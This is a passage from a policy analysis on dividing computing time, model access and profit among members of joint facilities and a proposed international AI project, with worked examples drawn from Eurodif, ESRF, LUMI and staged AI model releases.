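Itaipu's partners have to value power in dollars. Members can avoid this by lending each other the same kind of service and agreeing on the exchange rate in advance. European air forces do this through ATARES, an arrangement for trading air transport and refuelling. Its unit is based on the cost of flying a C-130 Hercules transport plane for one hour, and other aircraft count for more or less than one unit.

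Suppose a large transport plane is rated at three units an hour. If Belgium borrows one from Britain for 20 hours, it owes 60 units. Belgium can settle this debt without either air force having to ask its finance ministry for money. It can give Britain 60 hours on a C-130 or refuelling flights of the same value, or it can earn the units by flying for other members.

The Strategic Airlift Capability gives twelve states shares of the flying hours on three C-17 transport planes based in Hungary, and each state pays in proportion to its hours. Four long round trips could use up the annual share of a member with only 45 hours. Such a member benefits from being able to borrow hours in a year with an earthquake or an evacuation and return them in a quiet year.

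Exchange systems of this kind fail if the same members always lend. A country with a large fleet may accumulate credits that it never needs, while small air forces have too few aircraft to lend as much as they borrow. The usual remedy is to cap how much any member can owe. The cap should be low enough for a member to clear its debt within a few years, or lenders will start making excuses not to lend their aircraft.

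Carry-over is harder when the service loses value quickly. An hour of flying is worth about the same next year, but if the price of computing falls by 30% a year, an hour returned two years later is worth 49% as much as the hour lent. The borrower would have to return 2.04 hours for each hour borrowed. A supercomputer's members could either set an exchange rate like this or require repayment within the same year.

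### Eurodif: a share without deliveries

Paraguay disliked the price it received for its power, but could always use as much of its half as it wanted. Iran received nothing from its share of Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company that France founded with other European countries in 1973. Its plant at Tricastin, in southern France, produced fuel for nuclear power stations, but further enrichment can make uranium usable in weapons.

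Iran joined in 1975, under the Shah. It bought 40% of a holding company that owned 25% of Eurodif, which gave it an indirect stake of 10% and a claim to a tenth of the output. It also lent $1 billion for the plant's construction.

After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled most of the Shah's nuclear programme, stopped its payments to Eurodif and asked for the loan back. France refused to repay it, arguing that Iran had broken its contracts, and the dispute went to the courts. France also refused to supply uranium when Iran later revived its nuclear programme. France began to repay the loan in 1986, and a settlement in 1991 brought the total to about $1.6 billion. Iran remained an indirect shareholder but had no right to any uranium.

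Even if France had paid the whole $1.6 billion in 1991, Iran would have earned only about 3% a year on its loan. American consumer prices rose to about two and a half times their original level over the same period, so Iran would have got back less than two-thirds of the purchasing power it had lent.

Iranian officials have often cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home. The case is less one-sided than they suggest, because Iran cancelled its purchases before France refused to deliver. But it shows that owning part of a company is a much weaker right than possessing its output. The plant was in France, so Iran needed French permission to collect its share, regardless of its contracts.

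A member can protect itself by storing part of the output on its own territory or by making its payments depend on deliveries. It can also insist on automatic repayment, with interest, if the host withholds the member's share. NASA's partners had no such protection when NASA paused Gateway, and they now have to renegotiate the astronaut seats they had earned.

None of these clauses will make a host hand over something it believes a partner could use against it. A member should therefore pay less for a share of sensitive output. If the member thinks there is a 30% chance that the host will withhold a 10% share, that share is worth at most 7% of the output, and less if the host is likely to refuse when the member needs the output most.

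### Russia's shares after 2022

Russia was a member of two European X-ray facilities when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. It was the second-largest shareholder in one of them, the European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, and had agreed to pay about a quarter of the construction costs. The facility suspended cooperation with Russian institutions that year, so they could no longer use it as partners, although Russia had already paid most of its contribution.

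Russia's share of contributions to the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility (ESRF) is 6%. The list of contributions that ESRF published in 2024 still included that share, and the members' shares add up to 100% only if it is counted. The list doesn't show whether Russia is paying or whether its scientists are getting beam time.

Without Russia's 6%, a budget of €100 million is €6 million short. If the other members cover the gap in proportion to their shares, each pays about 6.4% more. Germany's share would rise from 24% to 25.5%, the share it paid before Russia joined. If they also divide Russia's beam time in proportion, their return ratios don't change, but a finance ministry that planned for 24% still has to find the extra money. If they cut the budget instead, all the remaining members may lose hours.

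Members also have to decide whether a suspension covers only a country's institutions or all its nationals, including those who work abroad, such as a Russian physicist at a German university. Banning only institutions seems fairer, and it is easier to apply because facilities already record where applicants work. It may also encourage researchers to leave the suspended country, which its government will resent.

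A suspended member that keeps paying has a return ratio of zero. The other members could keep its money, hold it in a separate account until the suspension ends, or release the member from its payments. Holding the money separately prevents the facility from profiting from the suspension but leaves it short of cash.

A member that leaves for good will want to be paid for its part of the machine. Suppose it paid a quarter of the €1 billion construction cost, and the machine has since lost half its value. The member's part is now worth €125 million. If dismantling the machine will cost €200 million, the member's share of that cost is €50 million, so a fair payment might be €75 million. Intelsat's yearly resets gave departing members a price of this kind. Without such a price, the remaining members have little reason to offer anything, and a member that expects no payment may prefer to keep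 its seat and votes.

### Pricing a latecomer's share

The Netherlands joined the LUMI supercomputer as its eleventh partner country when the machine was already in full operation. It received a national share of the computing time, according to CSC, the Finnish centre that hosts LUMI. CSC's announcement doesn't include the size of the share or the price.

A facility can set such a price in at least three defensible ways. Suppose a supercomputer cost €100 million, will run for five years, and is two years old when a new member asks for 4% of the remaining time.

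| Method | Price |
|---|---|
| The same as a founder paid for 4% | €4.0 million |
| In proportion to the years left | €2.4 million |
| In proportion to the value of the hours left, if it falls by 30% a year | €1.5 million |

The first method is the simplest, but it charges the newcomer for two years it missed. The third gives the best estimate of what the hours are worth. Founders can reasonably ask for more, because they committed their money before anyone knew whether the machine would work. A price well below €4 million also gives future members a reason to wait, and if enough of them wait, nobody will build the next machine.

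The newcomer's hours also have to come from existing members' shares or from new capacity. LUMI's partners already divided half of the machine among themselves. If a newcomer took 2 of those 50 percentage points and the others gave up time in proportion, Sweden's share of the machine would fall from 3.5% to about 3.4%. The founders' return ratios stay the same only if they receive the newcomer's payment or use it to buy more capacity. If the payment goes to something else, such as a training centre in the host country, the other founders have given up hours to fund it.

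### Turning leftover hardware into access time

If the EU helps pay for an AI gigafactory's equipment, EuroHPC owns a corresponding part of it for at least five years under a Council of the European Union regulation. If that part then passes to the private consortium that runs the site, the EU receives its remaining value as access time. If the consortium does not take over the equipment and the site closes, the consortium pays for decommissioning.

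This spares EuroHPC from selling used processors, but the amount of time the EU gets depends on how the equipment and the hours are priced. Suppose the EU's part cost €200 million and loses 30% of its value each year. After five years it is worth €33.6 million. If an hour on a processor still costs the original €1.50, the EU gets about 22 million hours. If the hourly price has fallen in line with the equipment's value, to about €0.25, the EU gets about 133 million. If the consortium's accountants write the equipment down to zero over five years, the EU gets nothing. The hosting agreement for each site should therefore specify how to value both the equipment and the hours.

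The rule mentions access time only for the EU, so a state that pays for equipment would need to negotiate the same right. None of this will help the public buyers in the July 2026 tender, because they will own no hardware. Any value left after their five years belongs to the consortium, and they should expect a lower price per hour in return.

### A checklist of clauses

A negotiator can check a draft agreement against the clauses in the table. The last column describes the likely signs of a gap in the agreement once the facility is running.

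| Clause | What it should specify | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer price | What a member receives for its unused share, how the price follows costs and market value, and whether it may sell to others | The payment stays the same while the value of the output changes, and the seller looks for compensation elsewhere, such as in the tariff |
| Carry-over | How long unused hours remain valid, at what exchange rate, and how much a member may owe | Members rush to use up hours at the end of the year, or the same members are always in credit |
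| Delivery guarantee | Where the output is stored, which permits the host grants in advance, and what it repays if it withholds a share | A member owns a share but needs the host's permission each time it wants to use it |
| Exit value | How to price a share when a member joins, leaves or is suspended, and who pays for dismantling | The accounts list a member that neither pays nor has access, or newcomers wait for a discount |
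| Review date | When the members renegotiate, and which terms apply if they fail to agree | The date passes and the old terms continue, with temporary deals on the most urgent points |

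## Dividing computing time, model access and revenue in a joint AI project

A joint AI project would have to divide time on its processors, use of the trained model, and income from selling that use. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) groups the ways of sharing AI's benefits similarly, into sharing resources, access and profits. Few proposals for a joint project give percentages. One that does is based on Intelsat, and another would use an ordinary company with shareholders around the world.

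### Forethought's equity plan

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". The project's nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries and four countries important to chip supply (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany).

| Holder | Equity | How it gets the equity |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Invests in proportion |
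| Eight other founders, together | 15% | Invest in proportion |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Receive half in equal national shares and half by population |
| Later buyers, including large companies | 23% | Buy in stages |

A country in good standing, meaning one that has not attacked members or trained very large models without the project's permission, apparently pays nothing for its equity. If so, the investors supply all the capital but own only 90% of the project, which gives each of them a return ratio of 0.9. The United States would pay 57.8% of the capital for its 52% share. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. In a project of that size, the United States would owe about $578 billion and the other eight founders about $21 billion each on average.

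The division of the 10% gives small countries more per person. Suppose 150 countries with a combined population of 6 billion share it. A country of 10 million people gets 0.033% of the total from the half divided equally and 0.008% from the half divided by population, or 0.042% altogether. A country of 1 billion gets 0.867%, so the small country gets almost five times as much per person.

Votes follow equity, and major decisions, such as when to release a model, need two-thirds of the votes. Companies can own equity but cannot vote. If companies bought all of the last 23%, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could make major decisions alone. It could also do so at the start, before anyone had bought those shares, if unsold equity carries no votes. In Forethought's summary of the plan, major decisions also need the consent of two-thirds of the founders,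 which would prevent this. The other founders should insist on that condition, because the draft treaty leaves it out.

The plan divides profit according to investment but gives members no quota of computing time or model use. Countries in good standing can buy restricted access through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests to a model running elsewhere. Members get the same benefits, plus profits, votes and the right to buy advanced chips. A founder with 2% of the equity could therefore own part of the model and still have to use it as an ordinary customer.

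Intelsat adjusted members' ownership shares every year to match their use, whereas Forethought would fix the founders' shares until a renegotiation, to be held by 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever comes first. Members whose use no longer matched their ownership could therefore argue over prices for years.

Forethought accepts that its choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks a small group may be the only feasible start. It also worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power, expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and has no current plans to develop the idea further. The percentages are best read as an opening offer meant to be acceptable to the US government.

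### Bostrom's open investment model

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes letting people and governments around the world buy shares in one or more AI companies. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Foreign governments, including rivals, could invest up to a high limit. Bostrom gives 20% per country as an example.

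Different classes of share would separate profit from control. In Bostrom's example, all shares earn the same profit, but a class A share has one vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares, while the other classes could be reserved for founders and for citizens of countries that accept common rules on AI. If a company had 900 class A shares and one class C share, the class C shareholder would receive 0.1% of the profit and cast 53% of the votes. A member could have a return ratio of 1.0 on its money and almost no say in what the company does.

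Listed shares would solve one of the problems that treaty organisations have when members join or leave. A newcomer would buy shares at the market price and a departing member would sell at it, so nobody would have to calculate the value of used processors.

Bostrom argues that open investment would also spread ownership more equally than an American government project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. He puts it at 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership and at 0.96 for a project that belongs only to Americans, in equal shares. By the same calculation, a coalition that divided ownership equally among its citizens would score 1 minus its share of world population. A coalition with more than a tenth of the world's people could therefore do better than open investment, if it did share equally. Bostrom replies to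 such comparisons that the fairer arrangements may never come about, because the governments and companies that now hold power have little reason to accept them.

Shares also give an investor no right to use the model. Bostrom thinks the host may restrict sales of advanced AI abroad, and possibly at home, for military reasons. A foreign government could then receive dividends from a system that its hospitals and armed forces were forbidden to use. Bostrom suggests spreading data centres across several countries and giving foreign governments a joint power to switch them off. The host would then lose more by a seizure, but these measures would not give anyone access to the model.

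### Free computing time for open models

The Council of the European Union regulation on AI gigafactories generally divides access time according to contributions, but it lets EuroHPC give some of the EU's time free to European projects that build open frontier models. The projects must win an EU-wide competition, and their models must be widely available to European public authorities, scientists and businesses.

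At the invented price of €1.50 an hour used earlier, the EU's time at one large gigafactory was equivalent to running 3,040 processors all year, or about 27 million processor-hours. If the EU gave away all its time, that would cover three or four training runs of 7.2 million processor-hours each. A small state would get the finished model without paying for a training run.

The competition will probably favour countries that already have strong AI laboratories, as merit review did at the ESRF. The winning team also keeps the experience of building the model, which is more useful than a copy for building the next one. A project that lets anyone download the model gives up most of the income it could have divided and can't recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous. The arrangement therefore suits models for translation or medical research much better than a model that can break into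 computer networks.

### Five members and their processors

None of these proposals sets out how members should divide a joint project's computing time. Suppose five members, A to E, contribute 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the cost. The project has 100,000 H100-equivalents. It uses 60,000 to develop a joint model and leaves 40,000 for the members' own work.

The next table compares three ways to divide the members' part. The mixed rule divides one-fifth of the time equally and the rest in proportion to contributions, so each member gets 4 percentage points plus 0.8 times its contribution share. The last column shows E's turning point against A (V/(W − V) in Grieco's formula), above which E would prefer no project.

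| Rule | Use shares of A, B, C, D, E | Return ratios | E's turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 50, 20, 15, 10, 5 | 1.0 for all | 0.11 |
| Mixed | 44, 20, 16, 12, 8 | 0.88, 1.0, 1.07, 1.2, 1.6 | 0.22 |
| Equal | 20 each | 0.4, 1.0, 1.33, 2.0, 4.0 | No gap |

The mixed rule doubles E's turning point and raises its capacity from 2,000 processors to 3,200. Only A loses time, falling from 20,000 to 17,600. B contributes exactly the average amount, so its hours are the same under every rule. But its turning point against A rises from 0.67 to 0.83 under the mixed rule, because A has less time.

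A turning point of 0.22 is still low. To raise it to 1, the members would have to divide two-thirds of the time equally. A would then get 30% of the time for 50% of the cost, a return ratio of 0.6, and would have good reason to build its own machine. Changing how the hours are divided is therefore not enough to satisfy a small member that is seriously worried about A.

Dividing any portion equally also gives countries a reason to join separately. If C were a group of three states that each paid 5%, they could join as three members. The equal fifth would then be split seven ways, and the three states' combined share of the time would be 20.6% instead of 16%. The agreement should therefore define who counts as a member before it sets the size of the equal portion.

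### Why the same model is worth more to some members

Once the joint model is ready, the project can give all five members a copy on the same day. Each member needs processors to run its copy, however, so members with more processors can get more use out of the model.

Suppose A has 180,000 processors of its own and E has 2,000. If the members split the project's time proportionally, A can run the model on 200,000 processors in total and E on 4,000, a ratio of 50 to 1. If they split it equally, A can use 188,000 and E 10,000, which is still a ratio of almost 19 to 1. If a model's value is proportional to the number of processors running it, E's turning point is 0.02 with a proportional split and 0.06 with an equal one.

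This probably exaggerates the gap, because a government will use the model for its most valuable tasks first. If value rises only with the square root of the number of processors, A gets about seven times as much value as E with proportional hours, and E's turning point is 0.16. In military planning or AI research, where ten times as much work may produce a decisive lead, the first calculation could be more accurate.

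*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) describes the same inequality worldwide. A few countries have priority access to AI chips and legal authority over them, while others have to rent. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) concludes that countries need investment in infrastructure, finance and technical support before they can benefit from advanced AI. Any right E has to a copy of the model should therefore come with a right to have it run.

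### Quotas with a guaranteed minimum

The project could run the model itself and give each member an inference quota, a fixed amount of use. Dividing the quotas by contribution, with a guaranteed minimum, helps E and takes much less from A than the mixed rule does. If the minimum is 8%, only E falls below it. E needs three more percentage points, which the other members give up in proportion to their shares.

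| Member | Proportional quota | With a minimum of 8% | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 48.4% | 44% |
| B | 20% | 19.4% | 20% |
| C | 15% | 14.5% | 16% |
| D | 10% | 9.7% | 12% |
| E | 5% | 8.0% | 8% |

E gets the same 8% as under the mixed rule, but A loses 1.6 points instead of 6. E's turning point is 0.20, almost as high as the 0.22 under the mixed rule.

D is most likely to object, because it pays twice as much as E for only about a fifth more use and would have received 12% under the mixed rule. A guaranteed minimum quota also removes E's reason to contribute more, since any contribution up to about 8% brings the same quota. The members can limit this by setting a minimum contribution, as France and Germany did at the ESRF. If members start to cut their payments towards that minimum, the guaranteed quota is too generous.

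The agreement also has to specify when members can use their quotas. If E's users send 80% of their requests during an eight-hour working day, they need 2.4 times their average capacity in those hours. If the members use all 40,000 of their processors to run the model, E's 8% quota averages 3,200 processors, but E needs 7,680 during the working day. A monthly total won't give E that capacity if A's users are online at the same hours and have priority. A likely sign of this problem is that E's ministries buy access from commercial companies while part of their quota remains unused.

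### Mythos and the problem of going second

Developers sometimes release a powerful model in stages so that trusted users can test it or prepare for its effects. In early April 2026, the American company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding software flaws. Anthropic called this a "head start" for defenders. The launch partners it named, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, were all based in the United States.

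*Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws by June, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Everyone who uses the repaired software benefits, including people in countries without access to the model. But a country whose power grid runs on unusual software still needs somebody to check that software.

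On 12 June, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and the more widely available Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. The European Commission responded that American controls should not be discriminatory (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026).

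*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the older Preview model. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access. Two weeks after the order, Washington let more than 100 "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, as the South China Morning Post reported in *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

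ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, after negotiations between Brussels and Anthropic (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). Selected partners had first received it three months earlier (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026)). Anthropic had predicted in June that many competitors would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. If that prediction is right, ENISA waited for between a quarter and half of the period in which the model was exceptional.

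The EU had no entitlement to Mythos because it had not paid to develop it. A member of a joint project would have an entitlement, but the host could still issue the same kind of order. A negotiator should therefore ask that the treaty exempt members from the host's export controls and list the few circumstances in which the host may suspend access.

Staging can be fairer if every member takes part in every stage. If the project opens a new model to 50 organisations first, the mixed rule would give the five members 22, 10, 8, 6 and 4 places. Each member would pick organisations that meet common security standards. E's four places might go to its cybersecurity agency, its electricity company, its largest bank and a university. No member would get access before the others, although A would have more testers.

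The project could also phase in certain abilities instead of the whole model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying system, with safeguards that limit Fable's performance in risky areas. On one test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. A joint project could give all members a version with safeguards on the first day and vet organisations before giving them the restricted abilities. This would satisfy a member that wants the model for research and public services, but a member that fears its partners' cyber capabilities would care most about the abilities still withheld.

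### Where the model runs

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led project among allies and describes two ways to give members access. Users could reach the model directly through the project's API, or the project could transfer the model to a licensed organisation in each member state, which would serve local users.

Direct access is easier to secure, but the host can switch it off. E would then be like Iran at Eurodif, which owned a share in a plant but could not collect its output. A local copy removes most of that risk and can also respond faster, but every additional site gives thieves another target. If each site has a 2% chance of losing the model to a thief in a given year, the chance of a theft from at least one of five sites is almost 10%. Much of the harm from a theft would fall on A, because it has the largest lead to lose.

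Forethought suggests a compromise in which the project encrypts the model and gives each founder part of the key. Unlocking it would take two-thirds of the founders, or four of five members, so E and any one partner could stop the other three. This gives E a way to retaliate if A withholds E's share, but E still could not run the model alone. Small members are probably best served by a few shared sites, at least one of them outside A's territory, with enough processors to meet their minimum quotas.

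### Dividing the revenue

Suppose the project makes a profit of €1 billion in a year from selling access to the model. Suppose also that its five members account for 60%, 18%, 12%, 7% and 3% of their combined use and, in the same order, 25%, 10%, 5%, 40% and 20% of their combined population. The next table compares five ways to divide the profit.

| Rule | Payments to A, B, C, D, E (€ million) | Return ratios | E's turning point |
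|---|---|---|---|
| By investment | 500, 200, 150, 100, 50 | 1.0 for all | 0.11 |
| By use | 600, 180, 120, 70, 30 | 1.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.05 |
| By population | 250, 100, 50, 400, 200 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.33, 4.0, 4.0 | 4.0 |
| One-fifth equal, the rest by investment | 440, 200, 160, 120, 80 | 0.88, 1.0, 1.07, 1.2, 1.6 | 0.22 |
| Equal | 200 each | 0.4, 1.0, 1.33, 2.0, 4.0 | No gap |

Dividing profit in proportion to investment is simple, and it rewards members for risking their money. But if members' own users pay for the model, their charges become part of the profit, so a member with heavy use and a small investment would be paying the other owners, as at Intelsat.

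Division by use returns those charges to the members that paid them. It makes less sense for income from outside customers, because A's own heavy use of the model did not earn that income. The project can divide the two kinds of income by different rules. Suppose €400 million of the profit comes from members' users and is divided by use, while €600 million comes from outside customers and is divided by the mixed rule. Members A to E then receive €504 million, €192 million, €144 million, €100 million and €60 million, respectively. A gets slightly more than its investment share, and E's return ratio is 1.2. This result depends on A being a heavy user, as a large contributor to an AI project probably would be.

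Dividing profit by population favors large, poor countries the most, and it raises E's turning point to 4. But it gives other members a grievance. C pays 15% of the cost and gets 5% of the profit, while D pays 10% and gets 40%. C's turning point against D is only 0.14, so C may be as unhappy as E was under division by investment.

People and countries outside the project may also claim a share of its revenue. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) argues that countries other than the one that hosts or taxes an AI company can also have a legitimate claim on its profits, because their workers, users, data, energy and research may have contributed to them. It lists possible responses, including royalties, internationally governed funds and formulas for dividing taxable profit among countries, but does not choose between them. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* discusses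 a "Windfall Trust", which would use a percentage of the returns from advanced AI to benefit everyone alive.

Such a trust would matter only if profits became enormous. If the five members gave it 10% of their €1 billion profit, each of the world's roughly 8 billion people would get about one cent. With a profit of €1 trillion, each would get about €12.50. The members could agree to a rising percentage now, while it costs them almost nothing, but they would have strong reasons to renegotiate once profits were large. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) note in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. A trust for everyone would have to pay citizens of both countries.

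*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* recommends taxes based on use, which a country could collect without owning equity. E's government would then receive revenue whenever its residents paid to use the model. The tax would raise little while residents used the model little, and it could discourage them from using it more.

The host's taxes can change the split under any of these formulas. If the project is an ordinary company, A hosts it, and A taxes profits at 20%, A collects €200 million before anyone receives a dividend. With its half of the remaining €800 million, A gets €600 million in total, while E gets €40 million. E's turning point falls from 0.11 to 0.07. Bostrom counts taxation as an advantage of his model because it would pay for public services in many countries, but the host collects first and probably collects the most. A treaty can exempt the project from the host's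 profit tax or add the revenue from that tax to the pool the members divide.

### Which combination narrows the gap

The members can compare these rules by adding up what A and E receive. At €1.50 an hour, the 40,000 processors for members' own work provide computing worth about €526 million a year. Including the profit, the members have about €1,526 million a year to divide. The table also includes the value of the joint model under different assumptions.

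| Division of hours and profit | Value of the model to A and E (€ million) | Total for A | Total for E | E's turning point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Not counted | 763 | 76 | 0.11 |
| Mixed | Not counted | 671 | 122 | 0.22 |
| Proportional | 200 and 200 | 963 | 276 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 200 and 200 | 871 | 322 | 0.59 |
| Proportional | 400 and 8 | 1,163 | 84 | 0.08 |

If E can get as much value from the model as A, equal access raises E's turning point more than the mixed rule does, and A keeps all its hours and profit. If the value each member gets depends on its number of processors, as in the last row, the joint model leaves E's turning point lower than if the members had divided only hours and profit. E should therefore negotiate first for an inference quota, a place in every stage of release, and engineers who can use the model, because these are worth more to it than a few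 more points of profit.

For most groups of members, a reasonable starting point would be proportional hours, simultaneous release of a version with safeguards, a guaranteed minimum quota, and a small equal portion of the profit. A would still get close to what it pays for, and E would get enough of each output to use it. But if E is a military rival of A, its sensitivity could easily be above 1, and it would not join under any row in the table on these grounds alone. It might still join if A would otherwise build the model without it.

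### What the largest contributor gives up

Compared with a proportional split, A loses the following each year. The last column values the processors at €1.50 an hour.

| Rule | Processors A gives up | Value of those hours | Profit A gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum quota of 8% | 632 | €8 million | None |
| Mixed | 2,400 | €32 million | €60 million |
| Equal | 12,000 | €158 million | €300 million |

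Division of profit by population would cost A €250 million, while division by use would bring it an additional €100 million.

The mixed rule reduces A's share of time by six points and its lead over E by nine, from 45 to 36. If A cares as much about that lead as about its own share (a k of 1), the change feels like a loss of 15 points. E gains only three, so A may resist the rule more strongly than E supports it.

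The joint model is A's main compensation. With its half of the budget, A could buy 50,000 processors on its own. If it used 30,000 of them (60%) to develop a model, it would have 20,000 left for other work. Under the mixed rule, the project develops the model on 60,000 processors, and A gets 17,600 for other work. A therefore gives up 2,400 processors and shares the model with four other countries, in return for a development effort twice the size.

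Forethought lists further benefits for the United States. Allies would share the cost, provide researchers, and promise to supply it with chips first in a shortage. Half the data centres would be on American territory, where their owners could more easily expand the electricity supply. For most of these benefits, the other members give up less than the United States gains, so they are better compensation than extra hours of computing time. Data centres are an exception, because each one on American territory makes it easier for the United States to cut the other members off.

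The members can also protect A's investment by applying the equal portion only to profit above a normal return. Suppose they divide the first €600 million in proportion to investment and apply the mixed rule to the remaining €400 million. A then receives €476 million and E €62 million. A gives up €24 million instead of €60 million, and it gives up nothing in a year when profit is €600 million or less. E's turning point is 0.15, so it gets about a third of the improvement that the full mixed rule would give it.

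This compensation may not be enough if A's private companies already have far more computing power than the project. A model developed on 60,000 processors is of little use to a country whose companies train on ten times as many. To address this, Forethought proposes that the project fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and that members ban frontier training outside it. A would then give up its companies' independence as well as some computing hours and profit, a far larger concession than any in the table. In return, the other members would need to offer something A cannot easily replace. The strongest candidate at present is probably a guaranteed supply of chips and the machines that make them.
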